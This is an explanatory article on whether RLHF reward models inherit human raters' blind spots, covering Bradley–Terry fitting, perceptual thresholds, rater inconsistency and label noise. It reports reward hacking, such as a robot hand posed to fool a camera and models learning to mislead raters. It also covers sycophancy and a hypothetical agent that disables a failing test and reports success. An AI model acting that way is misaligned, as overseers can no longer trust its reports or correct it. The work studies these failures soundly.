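# Whether reward models inherit the perceptual and evaluative limits of their human raters

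## How human ratings become a reward, and the argument that their limits come along

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would rate an AI system's output. Developers train it on ratings people have already given, then use its scores as the reward in training a second system, the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use it for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which nobody has managed to write down as a rule.

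Human raters work quickly, overlook things and sometimes lack the knowledge a task demands. If a reward model can only reproduce their judgments, it will reproduce their blind spots too. Whether it can do more depends on exactly how it is fitted to the ratings, so this section describes that procedure first.

### Comparisons, reward model, policy

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper starts from tasks such as scrambling an egg, where anyone can recognise the result but it is unclear how to write a formula that scores it from a robot's sensor readings. Having a person score every attempt is impractical because reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts. The researchers therefore collected a small number of human judgments and fitted a model to score attempts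 in the person's place. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and took three to five seconds to say which was better. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and all of the agent's rewards came from the fitted model.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same idea to language, using posts from Reddit. In an invented example, a tenant writes a long post about a quarrel with her landlord and mentions in the ninth paragraph that she is two months behind on rent. A language model writes two summaries of the post. Summary A reads smoothly but leaves out the unpaid rent, while Summary B is clumsier but includes it.

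In the first step, raters look at thousands of posts, each with two summaries, and pick the summary they prefer for each post. In the second step, developers fit the reward model. They usually add a small output layer to an existing language model so that it returns a single number for a post and its summary instead of text. They then adjust the model until the summaries that raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the third step, the policy writes summaries of new posts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards summaries that scored well. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Raters don't need to read any of the summaries from this last step.

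The method works, at least by the raters' own standards. People preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries and to those of much larger models trained only by imitation. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method standard for chatbots in 2022. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy.

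### From votes to a score

Raters supply choices, while reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every output a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

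The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead gives close to 100%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the probability that one beats the other.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions are bad. For a single comparison the loss is

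−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is small if the chosen output already has a comfortable lead and large if the model had it behind.

If 70% of raters prefer summary A, and d is the difference r(A) − r(B), the average loss is −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d)). The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, at d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. It is 0.61 there, compared with 0.69 at d = 0. At d = 3 it rises to 0.95, because the model then predicts a vote of 95 to 5 when 30% of raters actually disagreed. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the difference that reproduces the raters' split. An even vote gives a difference of 0, and a vote of 90 to 10 gives about 2.2.

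Predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so a score of 5 means nothing on its own. The figure of 0.85 also doesn't show why the raters split as they did. In the example, it favours the summary that leaves out the rent, because the calculation correctly reproduces the raters' bad choice.

Christiano and colleagues made one allowance for error. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people slip at a constant rate even when the better option is obvious. This assumption doesn't correct for mistakes that most raters share.

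### Reward models in 2026

When a program can check an answer, as with a sum or code that has tests, developers now use its result as the reward instead of a learned one. The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a now-standard stage of training that uses checked answers or answers graded against a written list of criteria (a rubric).

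Reward models are still used for tasks that such programs cannot check, chiefly open-ended conversation and writing. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA uses both in training. Each sample goes either to a checking program or to a reward model, and a separate model specialised in chat learns mainly through RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data.

Many reward models are now generative, meaning they write an assessment before giving a score. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) goes through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then rates and ranks them. The comparisons used in that stage of training include votes by the public. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the policy itself, guided by rubrics and only a small set of human annotations. In *Scaling Large Reasoning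 Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of these methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe learned evaluators as a way to make human judgment reusable, and add that the scores remain proxies for the intended goal. When fewer human ratings are used, the judge's assessments depend more on what it had learned before it was given any.

### True value, rating and predicted rating

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The true value of an output is how good it is by the standard the raters would endorse with full information and ability. The rating is the judgment a rater gives with the time and evidence available. The predicted rating is the reward model's output. In the tenant's case, summary B has the higher true value, but the raters favour A by 70 to 30, and the reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B.

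Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured true value, rating and reward on computer programs. The true value was whether a program passed every test for its problem, 34 tests on average, which people had written without a time limit. The rating was the verdict of a student who had ten minutes and could run the program. In a pilot study, the students had mostly relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. There were too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so the researchers built a crude imitation of one, which gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests. Its rewards correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as one student's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

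Human ratings can differ from true value, and a reward model's predictions can differ from those ratings. The usual test of a reward model measures only the second gap. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) notes that developers most often set aside some of the comparisons and count how often the model agrees with them. A model that shares its raters' mistakes passes this test easily. The alternative is to train a policy on the reward model and ask people to judge the results, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that this also relies on human approval, so failures of training and evaluation will tend to coincide.

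The gap between true value and rating has a simple mathematical form in the work of Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Call the true difference between two outputs Δ. The fitted difference in an ideal Bradley–Terry world would be Δ itself, or a fixed multiple of it. Xing supposes that the votes instead reflect

η + βΔ,

where β stands for how much attention the comparison gets and η for any pull that has nothing to do with true value, such as the order of presentation or an attractive format. A fitted difference of 0.85 may then mean that the outputs really are close (Δ = 0.85, β = 1, η = 0). It may equally mean that A is far better and hardly anyone noticed (Δ = 8.5, β = 0.1, η = 0). Or B may be the better one, with fluent prose carrying the vote for A: Δ = −3, β = 0.1 and η = 1.15 give 0.85 again. In Xing's terms a comparison can be hard because the outputs are close or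 hard because the difference is hidden, and under Bradley–Terry both come out as a small gap. More votes of the same kind fix the 70% more precisely and leave the three explanations exactly where they were.

The second gap can also remain even with unlimited data. Suppose the true order of three outputs is A, B, C, and 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because that difference is easy to spot. The majority is right about each pair. But Xing shows that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to votes in this pattern ranks B first, because each output gets only one score and B's large margin over C raises its score above A's. A reward model that is fitted perfectly by the usual standard may therefore rank outputs differently from most of its raters.

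### The inheritance argument

Many researchers treat it as obvious that reward models inherit their raters' limits. Wen and colleagues say so in a single sentence of background. In *RationalRewards* (2026), a reward model for generated images learns from another model. The paper lists among its limitations that the student inherits the teacher's blind spots, for instance in fine-grained physics, and that the preference data reflect their annotators' tastes. Neither paper explains the reasoning, which is roughly as follows.

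1. A rating depends on an output only through what the rater perceives of it and how the rater judges what they perceive.
2. Training makes the reward model predict ratings.
3. Nothing but the ratings decides what the reward model scores highly.

So the reward model can track only what raters perceive and judge.

4. A policy trained on this reward model will therefore neglect what raters miss, or exploit it.

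The first premise is nearly a truism. If two summaries differ only in something raters never see, or lack the skill or patience to assess, they can pick the better one only by luck. The second premise describes the loss function, which contains no term for true value. Casper and colleagues make the same point when they say that the training data record what people approved of, which is not necessarily what benefited them.

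The argument depends most on the third premise. The first two show only that the training signal has limits, and a model with another source of information might make up for some of them. Lambert and colleagues list a version of the third premise among the field's unstated presumptions, namely that the only preferences in a reward model are those in the data developers collected for it. They doubt this because a reward model starts as a language model, which may have biases of its own.

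The fourth step concerns the policy. An example from Casper and colleagues shows how it can come to neglect actions whose merit raters often miss. Raters always recognise that one kind of action is worth 1. Another kind is worth 10, but raters recognise this in only 40% of cases and value it at 0 in the rest. The first kind therefore wins 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives it a reward about 0.41 higher, so the policy learns to prefer it, even though the raters' own valuations of the second kind average 4. The policy can also learn to exploit the raters' limits. If smooth summaries score well and awkward facts spoil the prose, training will favour summaries that omit those facts, including facts the original language model would have kept. How far this goes depends on how hard the developers train the policy.

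The argument could fail in at least four places. The first premise is about a single rating, and an average over many raters may be more accurate than any one of them. Raters' perception and judgment are not fixed either, so developers may get better ratings by giving people more time, better tools or information about outcomes. The reward model may receive richer input than the raters did, and may fit their votes using features that none of them noticed. And a language model trained on a lot of text about tenancy disputes may already have learned that unpaid rent matters before it is trained on any ratings.

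## What raters cannot perceive and what they cannot judge

The inheritance argument assumes that a rating depends on an output only through what the rater perceives and how the rater judges it. Ratings can fall short of true value in four ways, which the tenant's summaries can illustrate. First, the rater may not be shown the relevant material. A rater who receives only the first eight paragraphs of the post cannot notice that a summary leaves out the unpaid rent. Second, a difference may be too small to perceive, such as a click too faint to hear in one recording of a synthetic voice reading the summaries aloud. Third, even after reading everything, the rater may lack the skill or time to judge a difference, because they don't know that arrears weaken a tenant's legal position or have only twenty seconds to decide. Fourth, the rater's preference may be unstable, so that they pick A in the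 morning and B in the afternoon without having learned anything in between.

Hidden and imperceptible differences are perceptual limits, since they never reach the rater. Lack of skill or time and unstable preferences are evaluative limits. The distinction matters because the two kinds of limit need different remedies. A second camera shows raters what was out of view, but it doesn't give them the knowledge they need to judge an answer about tenancy law.

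### Differences that raters are not shown

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the modern method. It describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Evaluators saw clips of its attempts from a single viewpoint. When the robot put its hand between the camera and the object, it seemed to be holding the object when it wasn't. The evaluators approved, so the reward model learned to score this pose highly and training made the robot produce it.

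The error follows from how a camera works. A single image records the direction of each point but not its distance. A point X to the side of the camera's axis and Z away from the camera lands on the image at

x = fX / Z,

where f is a constant of the lens. A fingertip 10 cm to the side at a distance of 1 m lands at 0.1f, and so does an object 20 cm to the side at a distance of 2 m. Shadows and apparent size give some hints about depth, but evidently not enough in this case. Casper and colleagues use the robot hand to make a general point: when raters see only part of the situation, no function of what they see can express how good the outcome is. Two situations that produce the same picture get the same ratings, and further comparisons from the same camera don't separate them.

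OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easy to estimate. The evaluators needed no extra training, so their errors came from the display rather than their judgment. The post doesn't report how often they were fooled. It does report that the same method taught a simulated backflip from about 900 comparisons, a task where evaluators could see everything that mattered.

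People can sometimes infer something about a hidden event from what happens before and after it. *IntPhys* (2018) measured how much accuracy they lose when they can't see the event itself. Its 540 online participants judged videos of physically possible and impossible events, some in full view and some partly behind an obstacle. In three sets of videos, the error rate rose from 18% to 30%, from 22% to 30% and from 28% to 47% when an obstacle hid the event. The last figure is close to the 50% that guessing would give.

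Developers can also hide information from raters by leaving out a whole channel, such as sound. Many studies of AI-made video play the clips silently, so participants can't notice speech that doesn't match the lips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI outputs that combine video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone. A reward model fitted to ratings of silent clips would get no training signal favoring good lip-synching, even if every rater had excellent hearing.

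### Differences below the threshold of the senses

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, has measured the limits of perception since a book by Gustav Fechner in 1860. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) sets out its main terms. The absolute threshold is the weakest stimulus that produces a sensation at all. The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that a person can detect with some chosen reliability. Weber's law holds that this change is a constant fraction of the original stimulus:

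ΔI / I = k.

If k is 0.02 for lifted weights, a person can tell 100 g from 102 g but needs a difference of 20 g to notice a change from 1 kg.

Researchers often measure a JND with a two-alternative forced choice, which *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019) calls a workhorse of the field. The participant must pick one of two responses on every trial, and the researcher plots how the answers change as the stimulus changes. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a paper on how people read charts, sets the JND at the difference that people judge correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and perfect reliability. In its example, people compare the correlations in two charts, and they can detect smaller differences when both correlations are high.

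Raters who compare two outputs are doing much the same task as subjects in a discrimination experiment, so a just-noticeable difference (JND) corresponds to a difference in reward. If 75% of raters pick the better output and nothing else affects their choice, the difference in Bradley–Terry scores is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. At half that difference, 0.55, about 63% still pick the better output. The threshold is therefore a convention, because the share of votes changes smoothly with the difference in scores, and many raters together can register a difference that each of them usually misses. A difference is absent from the ratings only when the votes are the same as they would be for two identical outputs.

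Recent studies show how close people come to being unable to tell AI-made media from real media. Most ask participants whether an item is real or fake and report the percentage of correct answers. That percentage can mislead, because someone who calls everything fake gets every fake right. A better measure is the share of fakes that people call fake minus the share of real items they call fake. This gap is 100 points for a perfect judge and 0 for someone who perceives no difference.

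The gaps in the table are calculated from four studies that report both shares. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgments of recordings through an online game and compared them with a similar study from 2021. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed students five-second clips of people speaking in public. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested 36 clips of historical scenes, films and landscapes. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) uses human judgments of still portraits.

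| Material | People | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 1,667 | 84.7% | 14.3% | 70 | *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* |
| Speech, 2021 | 472 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 46 | Müller and Choong |
| Speech, 2026 | 1,768 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 35 | Müller and Choong |
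| Public-speaking video, all generators | about 118 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 29 | Shykula and colleagues |
| Clips made from text by Veo 3 | 87 | 43% | 36% | 7 | Sarfraz and colleagues |
| Public-speaking video, LTX 2.3 from a starting image | about 118 | 25.2% | 24.0% | 1 | Shykula and colleagues |

Accuracy varies too widely between studies to say in general that people can or cannot recognise AI-made media, and it depends heavily on which items are tested. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately picked difficult images and found an accuracy of 54% among 165 users. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, measured 85.2% among 1,664 people. In the second study, participants on computers did 3.7 percentage points better than those on phones, and among phone users accuracy fell by about 0.6 points with each year of age. A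 developer who hires older raters working on phones will therefore collect ratings that reflect less visual detail.

Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have only become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing the traces of synthesis, because their accuracy on fakes has hardly changed. But more suspicious listeners should also catch more fakes, and these listeners didn't. The gap fell from 46 points to 35, which suggests that fakes and real recordings have become harder to tell apart. Changes in the material could also explain part of the fall, since the newer study covered 138 speech systems and the older one 13.

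The difference between real footage and the LTX clips in the table's bottom row comes closest to being imperceptible. Participants called these clips fake about as often as they called real footage fake, though with 107 judgments the margin of error is about eight points either way, so they may have been slightly able to tell the two apart. The clips do contain evidence that they are fake, since three software detectors gave a random LTX clip a higher "fake" score than a random real one 80 to 84% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Shykula and colleagues conclude that the traces these detectors use are not the ones people can see. A reward model fitted to these participants' verdicts would receive the same pixels as the detectors, but its labels would hardly depend on those traces.

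Physically impossible motion is a more practical test because viewers judge whether a clip is flawed, not where it came from. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) generated copies of real footage with five video models and selected those with clear glitches, such as objects passing through each other. They mixed these with an equal number of real clips, and 16 untrained viewers made over 12,000 judgments of whether the behaviour looked physically realistic. In third-person footage, viewers called the flawed clips realistic 25 to 37 percentage points less often than the real ones, depending on the video model. In first-person footage, the difference was 48 to 62 points. Viewers did better with fast processes and with objects that moved or broke, and worse with light and heat.

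These viewers clearly perceived something, but they scored far below the 100 points that perfect detection would give, even though the researchers had considered the glitches obvious. Some of the misses probably come from attention and playback speed. The expert annotators in the same project could play the clips in slow motion. AI judges did worse than the untrained viewers. The best of ten models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 19 points on third-person clips and 10 on first-person ones.

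Whether an invisible flaw matters depends on what the output is for. If a falling cup accelerates slightly too slowly and no viewer can see the error, it does no harm in a film, but a robot that learns from the same video may learn the wrong physics. *PhyProbe* (2026), which presents an automatic evaluator of physical realism, argues that human ratings are poorly suited to assessing video for robot training because raters tend to notice only obvious violations, respond to overall picture quality, and shift their scale as video generators improve. The paper adds that evaluators trained on such ratings inherit the noise and the drift.

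### Errors beyond the rater's skill or time

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that people evaluating model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues cite this result as evidence for a fundamental limit, since missing information or lack of time doesn't explain it. They also cite a 2022 study in which people missed security holes in code written with an AI assistant.

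More recent work on summaries found similar limits. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from an existing collection of human-written explanations of factual errors in summaries. The researchers found that these explanations often left errors out, and only a quarter were usable without changes. They had a language model propose further errors and checked each proposal themselves, but sometimes could not decide whether a proposed error was real.

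In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same texts. The groups seemed about equally strict, marking 176 and 154 errors in the longer texts, but they mostly marked different things. Their overlap, measured by F1 (1 for identical markings, 0 for no match), ranged from 0.11 to 0.34. If every mark were a real error and the groups worked independently, an overlap of 0.34 would mean that each group caught only about a third of the errors. The true rate may be higher, because some marks are surely false alarms, which also lower the overlap.

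Mathematical proofs take more skill to judge, and even specialists disagree about them. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several graders scored AI-written solutions to 18 research-level questions. In 144 comparisons between two graders, they gave the same progress grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, 56.2% of the time. If each solution has one correct grade, at least one of the two graders is wrong whenever they disagree. Graders disagreed in 43.8% of comparisons, so at least 21.9% of the grades must be wrong. Most of these errors would be small, as graders were within one point of each other in 89.6% of comparisons. The true error rate could be higher, because graders who agree can make the same mistake.

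The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Some disagreements arose because a second grader was unaware of a theorem the model cited and marked a valid solution as wrong. A reward model trained on this grader's judgments would learn to penalise valid solutions that rely on theorems the grader doesn't know.

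Time limits have similar effects on easier material. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judgments of long factual answers, which contain many claims, most of them easy to look up. An AI agent that checked the claims matched the correct verdicts more often than human annotators did. The researchers suggest that time limits and fatigue made the annotators less accurate.

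Better tools can extend what raters are able to judge. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges of AI-written proofs reported finding errors faster and more accurately when they had a machine-written summary of each proof. What raters can judge therefore depends partly on their working conditions, and a figure for how many errors they miss is hard to interpret without knowing what time, tools and training they had.

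### Ratings without a settled preference behind them

In the cases so far, raters could be wrong about a fact. A rater may also perceive and understand everything and still have no stable view to record. Survey researchers have known this since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people with no opinion on a political question answered it anyway, and that their answers at different times were nearly unrelated. Later work showed that people often construct a preference while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

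In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in two collections of ratings used in RLHF research. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, sometimes the same answer more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various requests from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material twice, and called the two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

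In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs were inconsistent. The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were exactly the same, so that nothing but the rater could have changed. They sorted them by the likely cause:

- In 25 cases the content gave no basis for a preference. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- In 14 cases several standards could apply. A neutral answer to the question whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.
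- In 4 cases the rater seemed to have misunderstood the task or read carelessly.
- In 1 case the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

These proportions describe only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings are empty. The researchers also assigned the causes based on their own reading of the content.

PluriHarms raters sometimes scored the same request very differently when its wording changed. The researchers identified three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings on these, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a more technical version of it. The 16.7% figure is better evidence of the effect of wording than the paper's broader finding that 36% of all similar pairs were inconsistent, because in more than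 half of those pairs one request really was more harmful and some difference was appropriate.

Less consistent raters were also more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median for consistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If those raters had answered at random around the same average as everyone else, removing them would have had a smaller and less one-sided effect. The researchers also found that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that a rater's background did little to predict them.

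The labels were not necessarily better after the removal. A person who rates nearly every request at 100 is both very strict and very consistent, because ratings at the top of the scale have no room to vary. This may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Some of the lenient raters may also have had a reasonable view but expressed it inconsistently. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. The 18.6% is best read as a measure of how much the labels depend on who is in the rater pool.

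Repeating questions exposes unstable preferences, but it doesn't show whether raters interpret the questions differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently, but their average describes a quality that neither had in mind. The reward model will also score the reply to "Hello", even though that reply probably has no true value, since people with full information and ability might still be indifferent.

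### Length, confidence and agreement

When raters can't tell which output is better, they choose based on other features of the outputs. Xing's formula for the fitted difference, η + βΔ, illustrates this. Suppose answer A is worse than answer B by 2 points (Δ = −2) but sounds more confident, which adds η = 0.5. With full attention (β = 1), the sum is −1.5, and only 18% of raters choose A. If the error is hard to spot and β falls to 0.1, the sum is +0.3, and 57% choose A. The confident tone adds the same 0.5 in both cases, but it changes which answer most raters choose only when they can hardly see the difference in quality.

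An assertive tone also skews raters' impression of how many factual errors an answer contains, according to a 2024 finding by Hosking and colleagues cited in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* These raters believe they are judging accuracy, so telling them to ignore style might not help much. Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can earn them better ratings.

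Length can hide errors in a simpler way, because raters may not have time to check every claim. Suppose a rater has five minutes and needs thirty seconds per claim. The rater can check everything in an answer with ten claims, but only a quarter of an answer with forty. The rater will then miss a randomly placed error in the longer answer three times out of four, even though that answer looks more thorough. Neat formatting may also make an answer seem more careful without making its claims easier to check.

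Raters find it harder to separate agreement with their own views from quality, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will sincerely judge an answer that repeats it to be more accurate. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they already think. Casper and colleagues report that it can increase with model size and that RLHF amplifies it in some cases, although models show it before RLHF and it was unclear how much of it RLHF causes. They also say that instructing raters to choose text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers, which violate no constraints because they contain little information.

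### A log that nobody reads

Some cases are hard to classify as purely a limit of perception or purely a limit of judgment. Suppose an AI agent fixes a program and reports that all tests pass. The rater's screen also shows a 5,000-line log, and line 3,812 records that the agent switched off the one test that failed. The line is legible, and any programmer would understand it. But at two seconds a line, reading the whole log takes nearly three hours. A rater with ten minutes can read 300 lines, or 6% of it.

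Casper and colleagues call this effective partial observability, because limits on time, attention or care can leave a rater in the same position as someone who was never shown the evidence. How closely the two positions match depends on how raters read. Suppose they compare this agent with an honest one whose report looks equally good. If each rater samples 300 lines at random, 6% of them find the line and vote for the honest agent, while the others split evenly. The honest agent gets 53% of the votes and a score about 0.12 higher, which is a weak signal. If all raters instead read only the first 300 lines, none of them reaches line 3,812, and the vote splits evenly, as it would if the log had been missing.

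Experts leave material unread too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers, some of them written by AI. One AI reviewer found a possible flaw in a paper's code that would make the paper's core data wrong. The scientist assessing that review commented that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out". Another scientist thought an AI reviewer's criticism was probably right but couldn't be certain because they hadn't gone through all the code.

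Raters miss the problem in the log because they lack time, which is an evaluative limit, but it affects the ratings as a perceptual limit would. Unlike the problem with the robot hand, this one might be fixed by a search. A rater who searched the log for the word "skip" might find the line in seconds, whereas the robot's clips contained no side view to find.

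## Random errors, which average out, and systematic errors, which do not

In the example of the 5,000-line log, raters who each read 300 lines at random give the honest agent only about 53% of their votes. A single vote is therefore very weak evidence, but the majority in a poll of 1,001 raters favours the honest agent about 97% of the time. If every rater reads the first 300 lines instead, they all miss the same line, and the majority is equally likely to favour either agent, however large the poll.

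Random errors are mistakes that raters make independently of one another, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel as ratings accumulate. Systematic errors are mistakes that raters share and that follow a pattern a model can learn. Because a reward model learns from thousands of ratings, it can become more accurate than its raters where their errors are random, and less accurate where their errors are systematic.

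### How votes pool

Suppose 11 raters compare two summaries. Each has a 70% chance of picking the better one, and nobody's mistake makes anyone else's more likely. The chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k) ≈ 0.92,

where C(11, k) counts the ways to choose k raters out of 11. With 101 raters the figure exceeds 99.99%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785: if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a large enough majority is almost certainly right.

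Developers often collect only one vote per pair of outputs, so there may be no majority. A reward model pools votes anyway, because it scores outputs by features that many pairs share. For example, 11 posts by people who owe money might each have two summaries, one that mentions the debt and one that omits it. A different rater votes on each pair, and eight of the 11 prefer the summary that mentions it. All 11 votes adjust the same weights in the model, which respond to something like "leaves out a debt".

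Under the Bradley–Terry loss, let d be the score advantage a summary gets from mentioning the debt. Each vote for the better summary, which mentions it, pushes d up with strength 1 − σ(d), and each vote for the worse one pushes d down with strength σ(d). At d = 0 every vote pushes with strength 0.5, so eight votes for the better summaries and three for the worse ones give a net upward push of 2.5. The pushes balance when σ(d) = 8/11, at d ≈ 0.98. The model will then prefer the better summary of a twelfth post, even if the person assigned to that post would have chosen the worse one.

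### When most raters make the same mistake

Now suppose the summary that omits the debt reads so smoothly that each rater has only a 30% chance of picking the better summary. A majority vote of 11 raters is then right 8% of the time, less often than any single rater, and a majority vote of 101 is almost never right.

When raters prefer the worse of two summaries 70% of the time, collecting more votes strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking. The fitted difference settles at 0.85 in favour of the worse summary. With 11 votes its standard error is about 0.66, so a tie is still plausible. With 1,100 votes the standard error is 0.07, and the data effectively rule out a tie. Checking whether raters agree doesn't reveal the error either. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of comparisons, and so do two raters who are each right 30% of the time.

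Real data contain both kinds of error, and average accuracy doesn't distinguish them. If raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of comparisons and 30% of the time on the remaining, misleading fifth, their average accuracy is 70%. A majority vote of 11 raters then gets 81% of comparisons right, compared with 92% if raters were right 70% of the time on every comparison. Adding raters moves the 81% towards 80%, because the majority of a very large group gets nearly every ordinary comparison right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

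### Experiments with scrambled labels

The best-known evidence that neural networks tolerate bad labels comes from image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct and about 10 went to each wrong digit. The best network still read 91% of new digits correctly. Photographs were harder. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network sorted small photographs into ten categories with 85% accuracy.

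Another of their experiments used 20 noisy labels per correct one and concentrated the noise on particular digits, making some mistakes more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. Rolnick and colleagues give much the same explanation for this tolerance as the summaries above. They say random labels push the network in directions that roughly cancel, while the correct labels push it the same way. More noise does require more correct labels. With ten random labels per correct one, the digit network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000.

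The theoretical limit lies where the correct label stops being the most common. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with unlimited data certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below

(K − 1) / K,

where K is the number of categories and the wrong labels spread evenly over them. The limit is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for a choice between two outputs. Wrong labels for a digit scatter over nine alternatives, whereas every mistaken vote in a pairwise comparison counts for the same wrong answer. Twenty random votes per correct one would leave 11 right votes in 21, or 52%. It would take nearly 900 such votes to match the reliability of the 11 raters who were each right 70% of the time.

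In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the labels in a reward model's training data with random values. Each original label showed, on a seven-point scale, which of two answers a person preferred and how strongly. They then tested the resulting models on two standard benchmarks, where guessing scores about 50%.

| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
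|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Replacing half the labels with random ones lowers the score by 8.6 points on one benchmark and 2.5 on the other. This reverses far fewer than half the preferences, because three of the seven points on the scale lie on the same side as the original label and one is a tie. About 71% of labels that expressed a preference still point the original way, 21% point the opposite way and 7% record a tie. The effect also varies by subject. With half the labels random, accuracy fell only from 89.7% to 87.8% on safety questions, but from 80.4% to 61.9% on reasoning. Reasoning accuracy then rose to 72.4% with three-quarters of the labels random, so the figures for single subjects are noisy.

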